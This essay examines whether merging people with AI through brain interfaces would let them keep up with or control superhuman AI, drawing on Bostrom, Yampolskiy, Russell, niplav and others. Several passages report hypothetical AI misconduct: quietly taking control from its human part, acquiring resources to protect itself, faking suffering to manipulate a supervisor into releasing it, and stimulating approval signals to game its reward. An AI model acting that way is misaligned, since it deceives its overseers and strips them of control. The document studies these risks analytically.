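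The AI in these cases is also far weaker than a superintelligence. Arbaugh's decoder moves a cursor, the UCLA copilot helps with a few targets, and the epilepsy device predicts one kind of event. Grok can do much more, but it was drafting messages that Smith could read and judge. Tom Chau, a biomedical engineer at the University of Toronto, told The Debrief that future systems combining AI with years of brain data might predict people's behavior further ahead, though he called this speculative.

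These users can overrule their machines because they can recognize a mistake. Arbaugh can steer back from the wrong square because he knows which one he wanted, and Smith can reject a joke that isn't funny. The physician with the muscle disease would know that she wanted a cure, but if the AI chose the wrong molecule, she couldn't recognize the mistake on her own.

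## Theory of combined systems and whether the human part would hold them back

Nobody has yet joined a person to an AI whose work she couldn't judge for herself, so whether merger would let her keep up with such an AI is still a theoretical question. Most of the theorists below doubt that it would. Some of the doubters think a link to the brain would add little to her abilities, while others think the combined system could be very capable but that she would slow it down.

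### Bostrom's case against implants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that brain implants probably won't lead to superintelligence. He begins with the risks of surgery, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled person might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return.

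Bostrom argues that the benefit of a brain implant would be small, because people can get most of what it offers through their eyes, ears and hands. He writes that "we do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. In a University of Pennsylvania interview, a researcher makes the same point about chess. To win a game, he would ask a computer for good moves, and he doesn't need to build it into his head. Sandberg told IEEE Spectrum that an implant that only supplied information would have to be much better than a phone, a screen or virtual reality.

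Bostrom argues that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking or learning. The eyes already send the brain far more data than a person can act on, and the visual cortex specializes in extracting meaning from it. A physician who received the whole literature on muscle proteins at once would still have to make sense of it with the same neurons.

To speed up a person's thinking, engineers would have to upgrade every part of the brain that interprets incoming information, which is almost all of it. Bostrom calls a device that could do this a "whole brain prosthesis" and says this is just another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone able to build one could run it outside the body, without surgery.

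He also doubts that people could download knowledge from one another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he argues that each brain represents concepts in its own way. A biochemist's pattern of activity for a protein would therefore mean nothing in the physician's brain.

Bostrom's argument about the metal case concerns how superintelligence might first arise, and for that purpose a computer on a rack is as good as one in a skull. Advocates of merger are asking what would happen to the person who merges, and a computer on a rack would not help the physician understand her cure. Bostrom's point about input does apply to her, because it implies that a link could not deliver understanding faster than her brain could form it.

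Serruya (2026), in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, supports that point by comparing humans with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, and can produce a similar range of sounds. Internally, though, humans have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and circuits for language. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," Serruya writes. Neurons also combine signals at no more than one or two hundred cycles per second. Serruya regards this pace as part of how the whole body computes, which better input and output hardware would not change.

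The comparison shows that good channels aren't enough to produce human intelligence, but not what would happen if a channel led to another mind. A bonobo linked to a superintelligence would be part of a system that could prove theorems, though few people would say that the bonobo had learned mathematics. The physician, unlike the bonobo, knows what a cure is and wants one. Advocates of merger need that difference to be large enough for the AI's work to count as hers.

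### Amdahl's law

Suppose the link works perfectly and the physician and her AI can divide a problem between them. Her part may still limit the speed of the whole. Computer engineers describe this kind of limit with Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that a machine can speed up, s is how many times faster it does that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. The denominator is the new total time if the old total was 1. The remaining work still takes 1 − p, and the machine's share takes p/s instead of p.

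The physician might need 1,000 hours to find her cure alone, while the AI might do any step 1,000 times faster than she does. If 5 percent of the steps must pass through her brain, they take her 50 hours, and the AI finishes the rest in 57 minutes. The whole job then takes about 51 hours, which is about 20 times faster than she could do it alone. If only 1 percent of the steps must pass through her brain, the job takes about 11 hours, which is about 91 times faster.

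| Share of steps done by the brain | Total time (hours) | Speedup | Share of time spent on the brain's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500.5 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51 | 20 | 98% |
| 1% | 11 | 91 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 | 50% |
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 0% |

A faster AI would hardly help. In the 5 percent case, even an infinitely fast one would leave the physician's 50 hours in place, so the speedup could never exceed 20-fold. A better link would help more, but only by reducing the time she spends communicating. If she spent half of the 50 hours reading and typing, and a perfect link removed all of that, the job would take about 26 hours, compared with one hour for the AI working alone.

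Advocates of merger want both the AI's speed and a person who does the thinking, but the table shows that these goals conflict. When the physician does 5 percent of the steps, she contributes substantially, but an AI working alone finishes about 50 times sooner. She comes much closer to keeping up when her share falls to 0.1 percent, but the AI then does 999 of every 1,000 steps. Two readers in the *SRG 4* discussion disagreed about a similar arrangement. One wrote that a team of humans with ever better AI "has no upper limit to intelligence", and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

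### How much judgment a person has to supply

The example assumes a share for the human. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) tries to explain where that share comes from when people direct AI agents. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to say what they want in the novel decisions, check the AI's work, and correct its mistakes.

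On these assumptions, a better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much effort. The person's effort falls to almost nothing only when the AI can handle the entire task. In one of Liang's simulations, a task of 5,000 decisions took 5,250 units of human effort when the AI could infer none of the person's wishes, and 300 when it could infer 99 percent of them. About 250 of those 300 units went into checking. Liang says the simulations illustrate the model but don't prove it.

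The model implies that merger could reduce people's involvement in the work, although advocates hope a close connection will preserve it. An AI with constant access to the physician's brain would probably become very good at predicting her wishes. It would then have fewer reasons to consult her, which would speed up the system.

Liang expected human judgment to remain essential in frontier research, and in March 2026 described AI as "mediocre at pushing the frontier". The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic's model found in October did push the frontier, but finding it required little judgment about what anyone wanted, and a computer can check a proof. Liang had allowed for exceptions in mathematics for this reason. The physician's problem is harder to hand over completely, because laboratory tests can show whether a drug repairs muscle but not whether she would accept its side effects.

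### Yampolskiy's prediction that the human part will go

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes several kinds of control with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

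Yampolskiy then considers combining the passenger and the AI into a cyborg. He grants that cyborgs might have an advantage at first, but argues that the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed the same, until the brain was "nothing but a bottleneck". He predicts that the human part would eventually lose its share of control "either explicitly or at least implicitly", because it would have nothing of value to offer a superintelligence.

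Explicit removal would be easy to recognize, because someone would disconnect the brain or take away its authority. In an implicit removal, the physician might keep her implant and still feel that she approved each step, although the AI no longer waited for her approval. Participants in experiments on agency easily came to feel responsible for movements that a machine or another person had made, so she might not notice the change.

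Yampolskiy doesn't say who would remove the human part, but competition could provide a motive. If one laboratory waits 51 hours for its merged researchers and another gets the same result from an AI in one hour, the first has a strong reason to use the AI alone. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation describes how that reason could grow, using the example of an airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces and flags possible threats. Changing a picture by less than 1 percent could make the AI of that time mistake a person for a bicycle, and a human might catch the error. As the AI improved, there would be less reason to keep the guard involved.

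This makes merger a passing stage, and some of its supporters agree. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) call a complete merger of brains and computers, by which they mean uploading, the final goal of intelligence augmentation. In his later paper, Yampolskiy notes that uploading or genetic enhancement might remove the bottleneck, but he thinks either would replace humanity with essentially a different species. McConaghy, whose plan ends with a purely silicon mind, welcomes such a change, and in the podcast episode *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)* he discusses why people might make the change at age 94.

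Yampolskiy's claim that the human would have nothing to offer is plausible if all that counts is finding better answers. But a slow participant can keep a place for other reasons. A company's owners may be worse than its employees at every job, but they still decide its purpose because the law gives them that right. A merged person might keep a similar right over an AI. Her position would then depend on the law, or on an AI that respected it, rather than on the implant, so someone without an implant could hold the same right.

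### Kitamura's limit on consent

A person could also keep formal control of an AI without being able to exercise it properly. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models this problem by asking how much a person with a brain interface can authentically consent to. Kitamura writes Φ for the brain's capacity to process information, F for the flow of information between brain and machine, and I for the amount of processing that the person can devote to consent in a given time:

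I = g(Φ, F), with F ≤ Φ

The function g rises with both quantities, but F can't exceed Φ. The highest possible value of I is therefore g(Φ, Φ), which depends only on the brain. For example, the AI might reduce a million treatments to a page, but the physician would still have to understand the page. A more powerful AI would not raise the limit on how much she could understand in a day.

Kitamura combines this limit with a scenario in which AI grows exponentially and people add only as much to their brains as they need to stay competitive. They need nothing until AI overtakes the unaided brain, and then an interface makes up the difference for a while. Eventually AI exceeds what an interface user can authentically consent to, and people need more brain tissue. Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Because larger organoids might threaten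 a person's sense of identity, Kitamura favors combining them with an interface so that a smaller piece of tissue would be enough.

In this scenario, an interface would be enough for only a short time. If the limit were ten times the capacity of an unaided brain and AI doubled in ability every year, that time would be about 3.3 years, since 2^3.3 is about 10. A limit of a hundred times would extend it only to about 6.6 years. These figures are illustrative, but exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

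Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that whatever processing determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. Someone who thinks an AI module could become part of a person would reject this assumption. Kitamura also counts organoid tissue, but not a chip, as part of the brain for this purpose, and does not explain why laboratory-grown tissue should be able to consent on the physician's behalf. If the reason is that the tissue would become part of her, a well-integrated chip might qualify too.

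Consent also doesn't always require a person to process everything they agree to. A patient can agree to an operation without following each movement of the surgeon's hands. She understands the purpose, the main risks and the alternatives, and trusts the surgeon with the rest. If the physician could consent to the AI's work in this way, the limit on her brain would not restrict how much the AI could do with her permission. But she would be consenting as a patient does, whereas Kitamura's users hoped to remain competitive participants.

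The limit on the flow of information, by contrast, is probably too high. Kitamura allows the flow to be as large as the brain's entire capacity, although Zheng and Meister found that people take in and express only tens of bits per second. More tissue might also help less than Kitamura expects. In the model, an organoid's contribution can grow without limit, but extra neurons would still be slow. Serruya adds that in current demonstrations with organoids in dishes, most of the learning happens in the digital decoder that reads the tissue. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly anyone could develop these technologies.

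### Setting goals rarely

Amdahl's law depends on how long the human's steps take, not on how much they matter, so the physician could spend an hour choosing which disease to attack and leave the AI to work for a year. Under Gustafson's law, another result from computing, the job can grow along with the machine, which makes this arrangement look better. If she spends 2 hours of a 40-hour week setting goals, and the AI works for the other 38 at 1,000 times her speed, it does as much as she could in 38,000 hours. She is no longer a bottleneck, as long as larger jobs don't require more decisions from her.

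Liang thinks they usually do, because people discover many of their preferences only when they see a result. Suppose someone gives an AI $10,000 and asks it to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. They may still object if the app is legally questionable, collapses after six months or serves a market they can't support. The physician might likewise ask for a cure and realize only later she would refuse one that left her infertile.

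These discoveries need not increase as fast as the work does. A single rule, such as never risking her fertility, could settle thousands of later choices. The AI could also learn from each answer. Suppose it had to ask her about the first decision, had a one in two chance of having to ask about the second, one in three for the third, and so on. On average, it would ask her roughly 9 questions over 5,000 decisions and 14 over a million. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of this kind of learning, but wrote that no current system had demonstrated it within a single task.

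So a person could set goals rarely and still determine what a vast amount of work was for. This preserves the part of the original claim about control, but not the part about thinking. It also makes the implant hard to justify, since the physician could answer nine questions by email. Unless merger helped her answer them better, she would be in the same position as someone served by a superintelligence.

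### Abilities that no screen could provide

Bostrom assumes that an implant would mostly carry information to the brain. A more ambitious device might add to the thinking itself. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a speculative essay that regards merger as necessary for humanity's long-term survival, argues that brains and large neural networks represent the world in similar ways. It claims that both encode ideas as patterns that combine roughly by addition. If so, a fairly simple translation could connect the two, and the only fundamental obstacle would be how much a device can read from the brain and write to it.

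The essay predicts that people could then download skills, gain new senses, share memories exactly and communicate without words. Networks of human brains and AI systems could eventually form hive minds. *telepathy is algorithmically easy* makes a narrower proposal, motivated by how inefficient speech and text are. Two people would talk while a device learned to translate between their brain activity. Ordinary language would guide the learning until the two people needed language less. This directly answers Bostrom's objection to downloading, because a learned translation wouldn't require a standard format.

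Speech decoders already learn each user's patterns, so differences between brains don't by themselves prevent a device from reading them. No experiment has come close to writing a concept into a brain, though. *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* proposes training an artificial network to predict a person's neural activity and write it back, but it calls the idea highly speculative and notes that its authors are not neuroscientists. Even if brains and networks represent ideas similarly, an adult brain might not be able to use thoughts it had not formed itself.

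If the idea worked, it would save more of the original claim than occasional goal-setting does. The physician might understand the drug, see why the AI had rejected the alternatives, and raise objections she couldn't have thought of before. The implant would be useful to her in a way no screen could match. But her neurons would still take time. If integration made her own steps ten times faster, her 50 hours would fall to 5, and the whole job would take about 6 hours, compared with the AI's one hour. To close the rest of the gap, she would have to hand more steps to the AI or replace the neurons.

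### A temporary lead

People might settle for staying ahead only during a critical period. The essay *Cyborg Periods*, as summarized by a commenter on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*, divides the history of each field into three stages. At first humans are better than AI, then humans with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI alone is best. Freestyle chess appears to have passed through all three.

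The 2023 post argues that people have no good future unless they become superintelligent too, perhaps as "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex", a source of emotion within a much larger mind. Its author guessed that the necessary technology was about 15 years away and that humans would lose control of AI in about six years. Another commenter saw essentially no chance of such an upgrade within 15 years, because nobody yet knew how to raise average human intelligence significantly, let alone push people beyond the current human peak.

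Another commenter on the post expects enhanced people to keep up with advanced AI for no more than "a few weeks or months", because research would keep improving the AI while brains stayed much the same. By then, the merged people would be "basically AI systems". Any lasting benefit from a lead would have to come from better decisions made early, while people still had influence.

Bostrom reached a similar view about biological enhancement, such as genetic engineering. He wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that it would not let people keep up with machines and would even make machines overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it would be better, on balance, to have more competent humans oversee the transition.

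This gives merger a use even if the human part eventually becomes a burden. But the benefit depends on timing, and a lead in one field doesn't guarantee a lead in another. Companies are still testing implants on patients, while AI alone already outperforms human-AI teams at many of the tasks researchers have tested. For those tasks, a human may no longer improve the system by the time healthy people can get an implant.

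## Arguments on whether merger would make powerful AI safer

Connecting a person to an AI might be worthwhile even if the person slowed it down, as long as the connection made the AI safer. Altman and Musk have both argued that it would. Altman hopes merger will end a rivalry between humans and AI as two species, and Musk hopes it will keep AI under the control of human wishes.

### From one team to one body

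Altman argues that people and superhuman AI will fight because both will want to dominate, so they should become one team. But an AI could come into conflict with people without wanting to dominate them. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that almost any objective gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because "it's hard to fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI with the sole aim of curing muscle disease might compete with people for electricity and laboratories without aiming to dominate them. Similarly, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats. Humans did this without gorillas competing with them for dominance.

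The danger is therefore plausible, but Altman's remedy doesn't require a merger, since members of a team can care about each other in separate bodies. Russell notes that a human-AI team will fail if its members' objectives conflict, so forming a team doesn't solve the problem of aligning those objectives.

Sharing a body doesn't solve it either. A smoker trying to quit has only one brain and still reaches for the cigarette. By his own account, Altman had started to merge with software that was working against him. He counts social media as part of a merge that has already begun, and he wrote that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". He had become addicted to the internet and was angry and unhappy more often.

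An advocate could answer that a shared body gives both the human and the AI a stake in its survival. If the physician's AI would die with her, it would have a reason to keep her alive. But software can usually be copied to another computer, after which the AI would no longer need her. Even an AI that did need her might keep her alive while overruling her choices.

A complete fusion would end the conflict because no separate parties would remain to disagree. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) discusses fiction in which advanced technology leads people to combine with one another, leaving fewer of them. This outcome would fit poorly with Altman's aim of a team whose members care about each other, since a single merged being would have no one else to care about.

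### Whether a wider channel keeps people in charge

Musk told Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that a faster link between the cortex and computers would "solve the control problem" if everyone who wanted it could have it. He said nobody would have to fear an AI dictator, because "we are the AI, collectively". He called this a prediction of the best available outcome and said he wasn't advocating it.

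He models merger on the way the cortex serves the limbic system. He admitted that the two occasionally disagree, but said he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls the comparison leaky, because neither part of the brain confronts the other as a more intelligent system with different goals. Unlike an AI and its user, the two parts also evolved together, and a cortex that neglected the body's needs died with the body.

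A fast connection also doesn't determine who gives the orders. Russell describes an online retailer's warehouse where robots bring storage bins to a worker. This makes her more productive than earlier workers, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. A faster link would let the algorithms direct her more closely. To be in charge, she would need the authority to set the warehouse's aims and refuse instructions.

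A brain interface could help someone supervise an AI, but niplav thinks the advantage would be temporary. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers or inspect its internal workings, and an interface would mainly let them do it faster. If it doubled the supervisor's speed and the AI then became twice as fast, the advantage would be gone. niplav grants that a supervisor with an interface might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch it hiding something. But an AI that understood human psychology might manipulate what the supervisor saw, for example by faking signs of suffering so that the supervisor would release it.

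### An AI safe enough to connect

niplav also objects that merger helps only if the AI is already aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend it to have.

If the physician's AI is not aligned and she can interfere with its plans, it has a reason to remove her from the system, because it can reach its own goals more reliably without her. A link that writes to her brain would also give it a new way to influence her. Humans have long experience with verbal manipulation, but niplav doubts that the brain could withstand a direct attack on its neurons. If the AI is aligned, she can connect to it safely, but it would be just as safe if she used it without the link.

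This objection assumes that an AI is either aligned or not, and that an unaligned one pursues its objective as far as it can. Real systems may fall somewhere in between. An AI might be safe enough for a limited link, and the link might then make it safer. niplav describes one such design, in which people with brain interfaces replace the part of an AI most likely to go wrong. For example, they might do the long-term planning while the AI handled the short-term steps. The people would then serve a real safety function, but they would plan at human speed, so a competitor could move faster by leaving them out.

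Other supporters expect the connection itself to align the AI. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could. But the connection only gives the AI more information about a person. Whether the AI uses that information to help her depends on how its developers trained it.

### Learning from a person's reactions

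However, developers could use the information in training. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI with enough data from a user's brain might express the user's desires better than the user could. The physician may never have thought to mention that she would refuse a drug that dulled her sense of taste. If her brain reacted as soon as the AI considered such a drug, the AI could rule it out without asking her. This is the best reply to niplav's objection, because the link would help produce the alignment that merger needs.

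Researchers have tried a simple version using error-related potentials, brain signals that occur when someone sees an unexpected mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that people produce these signals involuntarily, so an observer can give feedback without stopping to rate anything.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), an AI agent learned to manipulate objects. A decoder used scalp recordings to estimate how likely a human observer was to see each action as a mistake, and that estimate became part of the agent's reward. An agent rewarded only for completing the task succeeded 22 percent of the time on average. Adding the brain signal raised this to 37 percent at the best setting, but giving the signal the most weight lowered it to 14 percent. The spread around each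 average was larger than the average itself, so the improvement may not be reliable.

An error signal also comes only after the error, which is too late if a drug has already damaged the physician's heart. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) tries to avoid this delay by training a model to predict people's brain responses from images of a driving scene. The predictions then help train a self-driving system without live brain recordings. If this worked for more complicated wishes, an AI could learn from volunteers wearing electrode caps, and nobody would have to merge with it.

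To learn what a person wants, an AI would have to distinguish a reaction from a considered judgment. The physician might flinch at the thought of an injection she has decided to accept. Her brain also can't signal an error she doesn't notice, and a superintelligence could make many that are too subtle for her to see. Decoders also need data from each user. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), which measures blood oxygen instead of electrical activity, adjusts a general model to each person with some of their own recordings.

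Researchers would also have to know which brain activity represents a person's values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes inferring the brain's reward functions as an unsolved challenge, and adds that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate goals separate from habits and from goals that are only means to other ends.

Even perfect knowledge of the physician's wishes would not be enough. Russell points out that a machine may predict that its plan will cause problems for people and still carry it out, because avoiding those problems is not part of its objective. If developers instead rewarded the AI for signs of her approval, it might learn to produce those signs directly. An AI that could write to her brain might do this by stimulating the feeling of approval. A device that could only read her brain would prevent that, but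 it would be a monitor for training AI, which falls far short of merging two minds.

### Which would come first

Merger can protect people from superhuman AI only if it is available in time. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk expected in July 2026 that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years (about 2031) and that humans would lose control within ten (by about 2036). Muskwiki's *Merging with AI*, an unofficial digest of his interviews, reports that in 2024 he put a cyborg future ten to fifteen years away, between 2034 and 2039. By these dates, merger would arrive three to eight years after AI had surpassed humanity, and possibly after people had lost control of it.

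Some forecasters think there may be even less time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil has a later median date for full automation, 2040. The founders of Merge Labs expect their research to take many years, so its technology might be ready by 2040 but almost certainly not by 2028.

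The technology for merger is also far from ready. *Not Prosthetics* estimates that communicating with the brain in its own terms would take a few hundred million connections, about a million times the 256 electrodes in Casey Harrell's speech implant. Such a device would need fiber optic cables, an external power supply and probably a pump to carry heat out of the skull. According to the post, neither regulators nor insurers would be likely to accept it.

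AI could speed up the research needed for merger. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says OpenAI will collaborate on scientific AI models for that purpose. But designing an implant faster would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. An AI that could replace most of the remaining research would also be close to the kind that merger is meant to protect people from.

*We have to Upgrade* expresses the hope that people will keep control of AI long enough to enhance themselves, but the order could be reversed. In the most favorable case, researchers would first build an aligned superintelligence, which would then design a safe interface. It might even work out how to give the physician knowledge of a protein as a thought. She could then decline to merge without putting herself in danger, so advocates of merger would need a reason other than safety to recommend it.

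This order also avoids Russell's objection that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". He still thinks the brain might adapt to extra memory, just as people learn to use robotic arms and cochlear implants even though engineers don't fully understand the brain's code.

Altman could reply that AI development probably can't be stopped, and Russell agrees that a ban would be difficult. Russell would instead design machines to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Nobody has shown that this will work for a superintelligence. But it would make the people who build AI responsible for safety, whereas merger would mean asking billions of others to have an operation.

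### Who controls the link

Even if the AI were safe, its users would still depend on the company that runs it. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to use AI operating systems that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The noisier the signal, the more the result depends on the model's estimate of what the user meant. A software update could change those estimates overnight, and a physician using the interface might notice only that she had begun to make different decisions.

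Intruders could exploit the same dependence. In 2016 Musk warned that if a small group controlled advanced AI, a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal it. His warning applies equally to a company that can update millions of implants, since anyone who took over its update system could reach all its users at once. Stolen recordings of the physician's brain responses would reveal what frightens her, and she could not change those responses as she could a stolen password.

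Governments might obtain brain data legally. In an essay supporting merger, Hyperdimensional asks what subpoenas and warrants would look like once devices record what happens in people's minds. The essay's main concern is that people may be unable to opt out. niplav also cites an analysis of how brain interfaces might contribute to stable worldwide totalitarianism, since a regime that could detect dissent before anyone voiced it would be very hard to remove.

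Musk's argument that merger would spread power therefore depends on more than cheap implants. Billions of people own smartphones, but a few companies control the software. Each new customer would add to the implant maker's power unless users could choose which AI their implant connected to, have independent experts inspect the implant, and change suppliers without another operation.

If merger did spread power, it could create a different danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes human control. *We have to Upgrade* warns that awful people would gain far more leverage. If a billion people had superhuman abilities and one in a million of them wanted to cause mass death, a thousand people with those abilities would want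 to do so.

Hyperdimensional's essay offers some reassurance with Alexis de Tocqueville's idea that when everyone gains the same opportunities, each person remains weak beside all the others. That may hold in business or politics, where rivals can check one another. It is less reassuring about an engineered virus, because defenders would have to stop every attacker.

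## Theory of hybrid uploads and whether the person survives in them

Amdahl's law implies that a merged person's living neurons will slow any AI that has to wait for them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their "biological core entirely". They could replace the brain gradually, or scan it and load the scan into a computer, and then enhance the result. Either method raises the question of whether the person would survive. A hybrid upload, which includes added AI modules, also raises the question of how much of the result would be the person.

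### Three designs

Suppose the physician with the muscle disease keeps her living brain and connects it to a large external processor, like the co-brain in McConaghy's plan. The human part ends where her tissue meets the device. Any step that passes through her neurons still takes as long as it does now, and human habits of thought still limit her.

She could instead have artificial parts take over her brain's work one at a time until no living parts remain. Partway through, her brain would contain both living and artificial parts, but the artificial ones would not be a separate AI, because each does a job that her own neurons used to do. She would think no faster at that stage, because each substitute has to match the timing of the living neurons around it. One that fired a thousand times sooner would disrupt the activity it was meant to preserve. Engineers could speed up the whole brain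 only after replacing the last neurons, and she would then have the same habits of thought at a higher speed.

In the third design, she is a complete upload that calls on AI modules for memory, planning or reasoning. Both parts are software, so the border between them lies in how the program is organized. A translator turns activity in the emulated neurons into requests to the modules, and turns the answers back into neural activity. Fast enough hardware removes the speed limit of neurons, but the uploaded part keeps its other human limits. Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi, in a chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, note that human attention and working memory handle only about four chunks of information at a time. A faithful upload would have the same limit, so the physician would go through the literature on muscle proteins very quickly,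 but still only about four items at a time. A planning module could consider thousands at once, but the module would then be doing the planning instead of her.

### How far brain emulation has come

The second and third designs both require artificial parts that work like a particular person's neurons, which researchers are still far from making. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, which Google and its partners released in September. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord resembles a spinal cord, so researchers can now trace paths from the fly's senses to the neurons that drive its movements. Verifying and labeling such a map still takes people years.

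Eon Systems' simulated fly, which walked and groomed itself in March 2026, used a smaller map of a fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. According to the company's statement in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, an earlier model without a body predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. Nexithon Technologies gives 91 percent for the version with a body. The Decoder reported in March that Eon had published the brain model's code but not the new part, which connects the model to the body. Skeptics in Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* (2026) object that the scan lacked critical motor neurons. If so, other software presumably turned the brain's output into leg movements and may partly explain the walking.

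The largest brain simulations cover far more neurons than the largest brain maps. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, describes a supercomputer model of a whole mouse cortex, built for virtual experiments on diseases such as epilepsy. The model has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter with about 120,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The simulation therefore can't reproduce the complete wiring of any individual mouse, whereas an upload would have to reproduce an individual. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole.

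Wiring alone may not be enough, either. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* notes that these reconstructions don't label key proteins, which makes it harder to work out what the circuits do. Modelers also need recordings of neural activity, and Januszewski and Jain's team has released preliminary data that combine recordings and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain by about 2028, but a mouse brain has 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

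### Schneider's argument that merging could end the person

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) imagines a clinic that sells a package called "Merge". Over five years, it augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud. The resulting superintelligent mind might have the customer's memories and still be someone else. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree about that.

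If a person is her body and brain, Merge kills her at some point, because it removes brain tissue and thought can't move to another material. An external processor that left her brain intact would be much safer.

If a person is a soul, she needs some reason to believe that the soul would stay with the altered brain. It is hard to see how an engineer could give her one.

If a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs and character, she could survive in silicon, provided the pattern did not change too drastically. Many supporters of uploading hold a version of this view. Kurzweil, for example, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

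If there is no lasting self, Merge can't end her. She might still buy it, for instance because she thinks the world would be better with more intelligence in it.

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue against the pattern view. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still in the scanner and still dying, while the android starts a new life with his memories. They can't both be Jake, so having his pattern is not enough to be him. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner does, so the android is at best a replacement.

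Chalmers answers that some things do jump from place to place. Yale University, for example, moved to New Haven early in its history, perhaps by decree, without passing through the towns in between. Schneider and Corabi reply that a university exists by convention and a human being does not. Their reply is reasonable, but it assumes that there is a deep fact, independent of convention, about where a person begins and ends. Chalmers suspects that there may be no such fact, in which case survival partly depends on which connections to a future self people care about.

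Schneider does not claim to know which view of the person is right. That uncertainty is dangerous because someone could buy Merge expecting a longer life and die from it. Asking the customer afterwards would not settle the question, since a mind with her memories would claim to be her whether or not she had survived. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 931 philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31 percent toward the view that the person dies.

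Turner and Schneider therefore propose requiring sellers of brain enhancements to disclose the dispute, as they would a medical risk. They also advise people to supplement brain tissue rather than replace it, in case the brain view is correct.

### Chalmers's case for gradual replacement

Chalmers first asks whether the physician would remain conscious. If each artificial neuron responds exactly as the old one did, her behavior never changes, so she keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness could disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would take her from full consciousness to none. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing a dress as red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone could reason normally and be so wrong about her own experience. He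 concludes that her consciousness would most probably remain.

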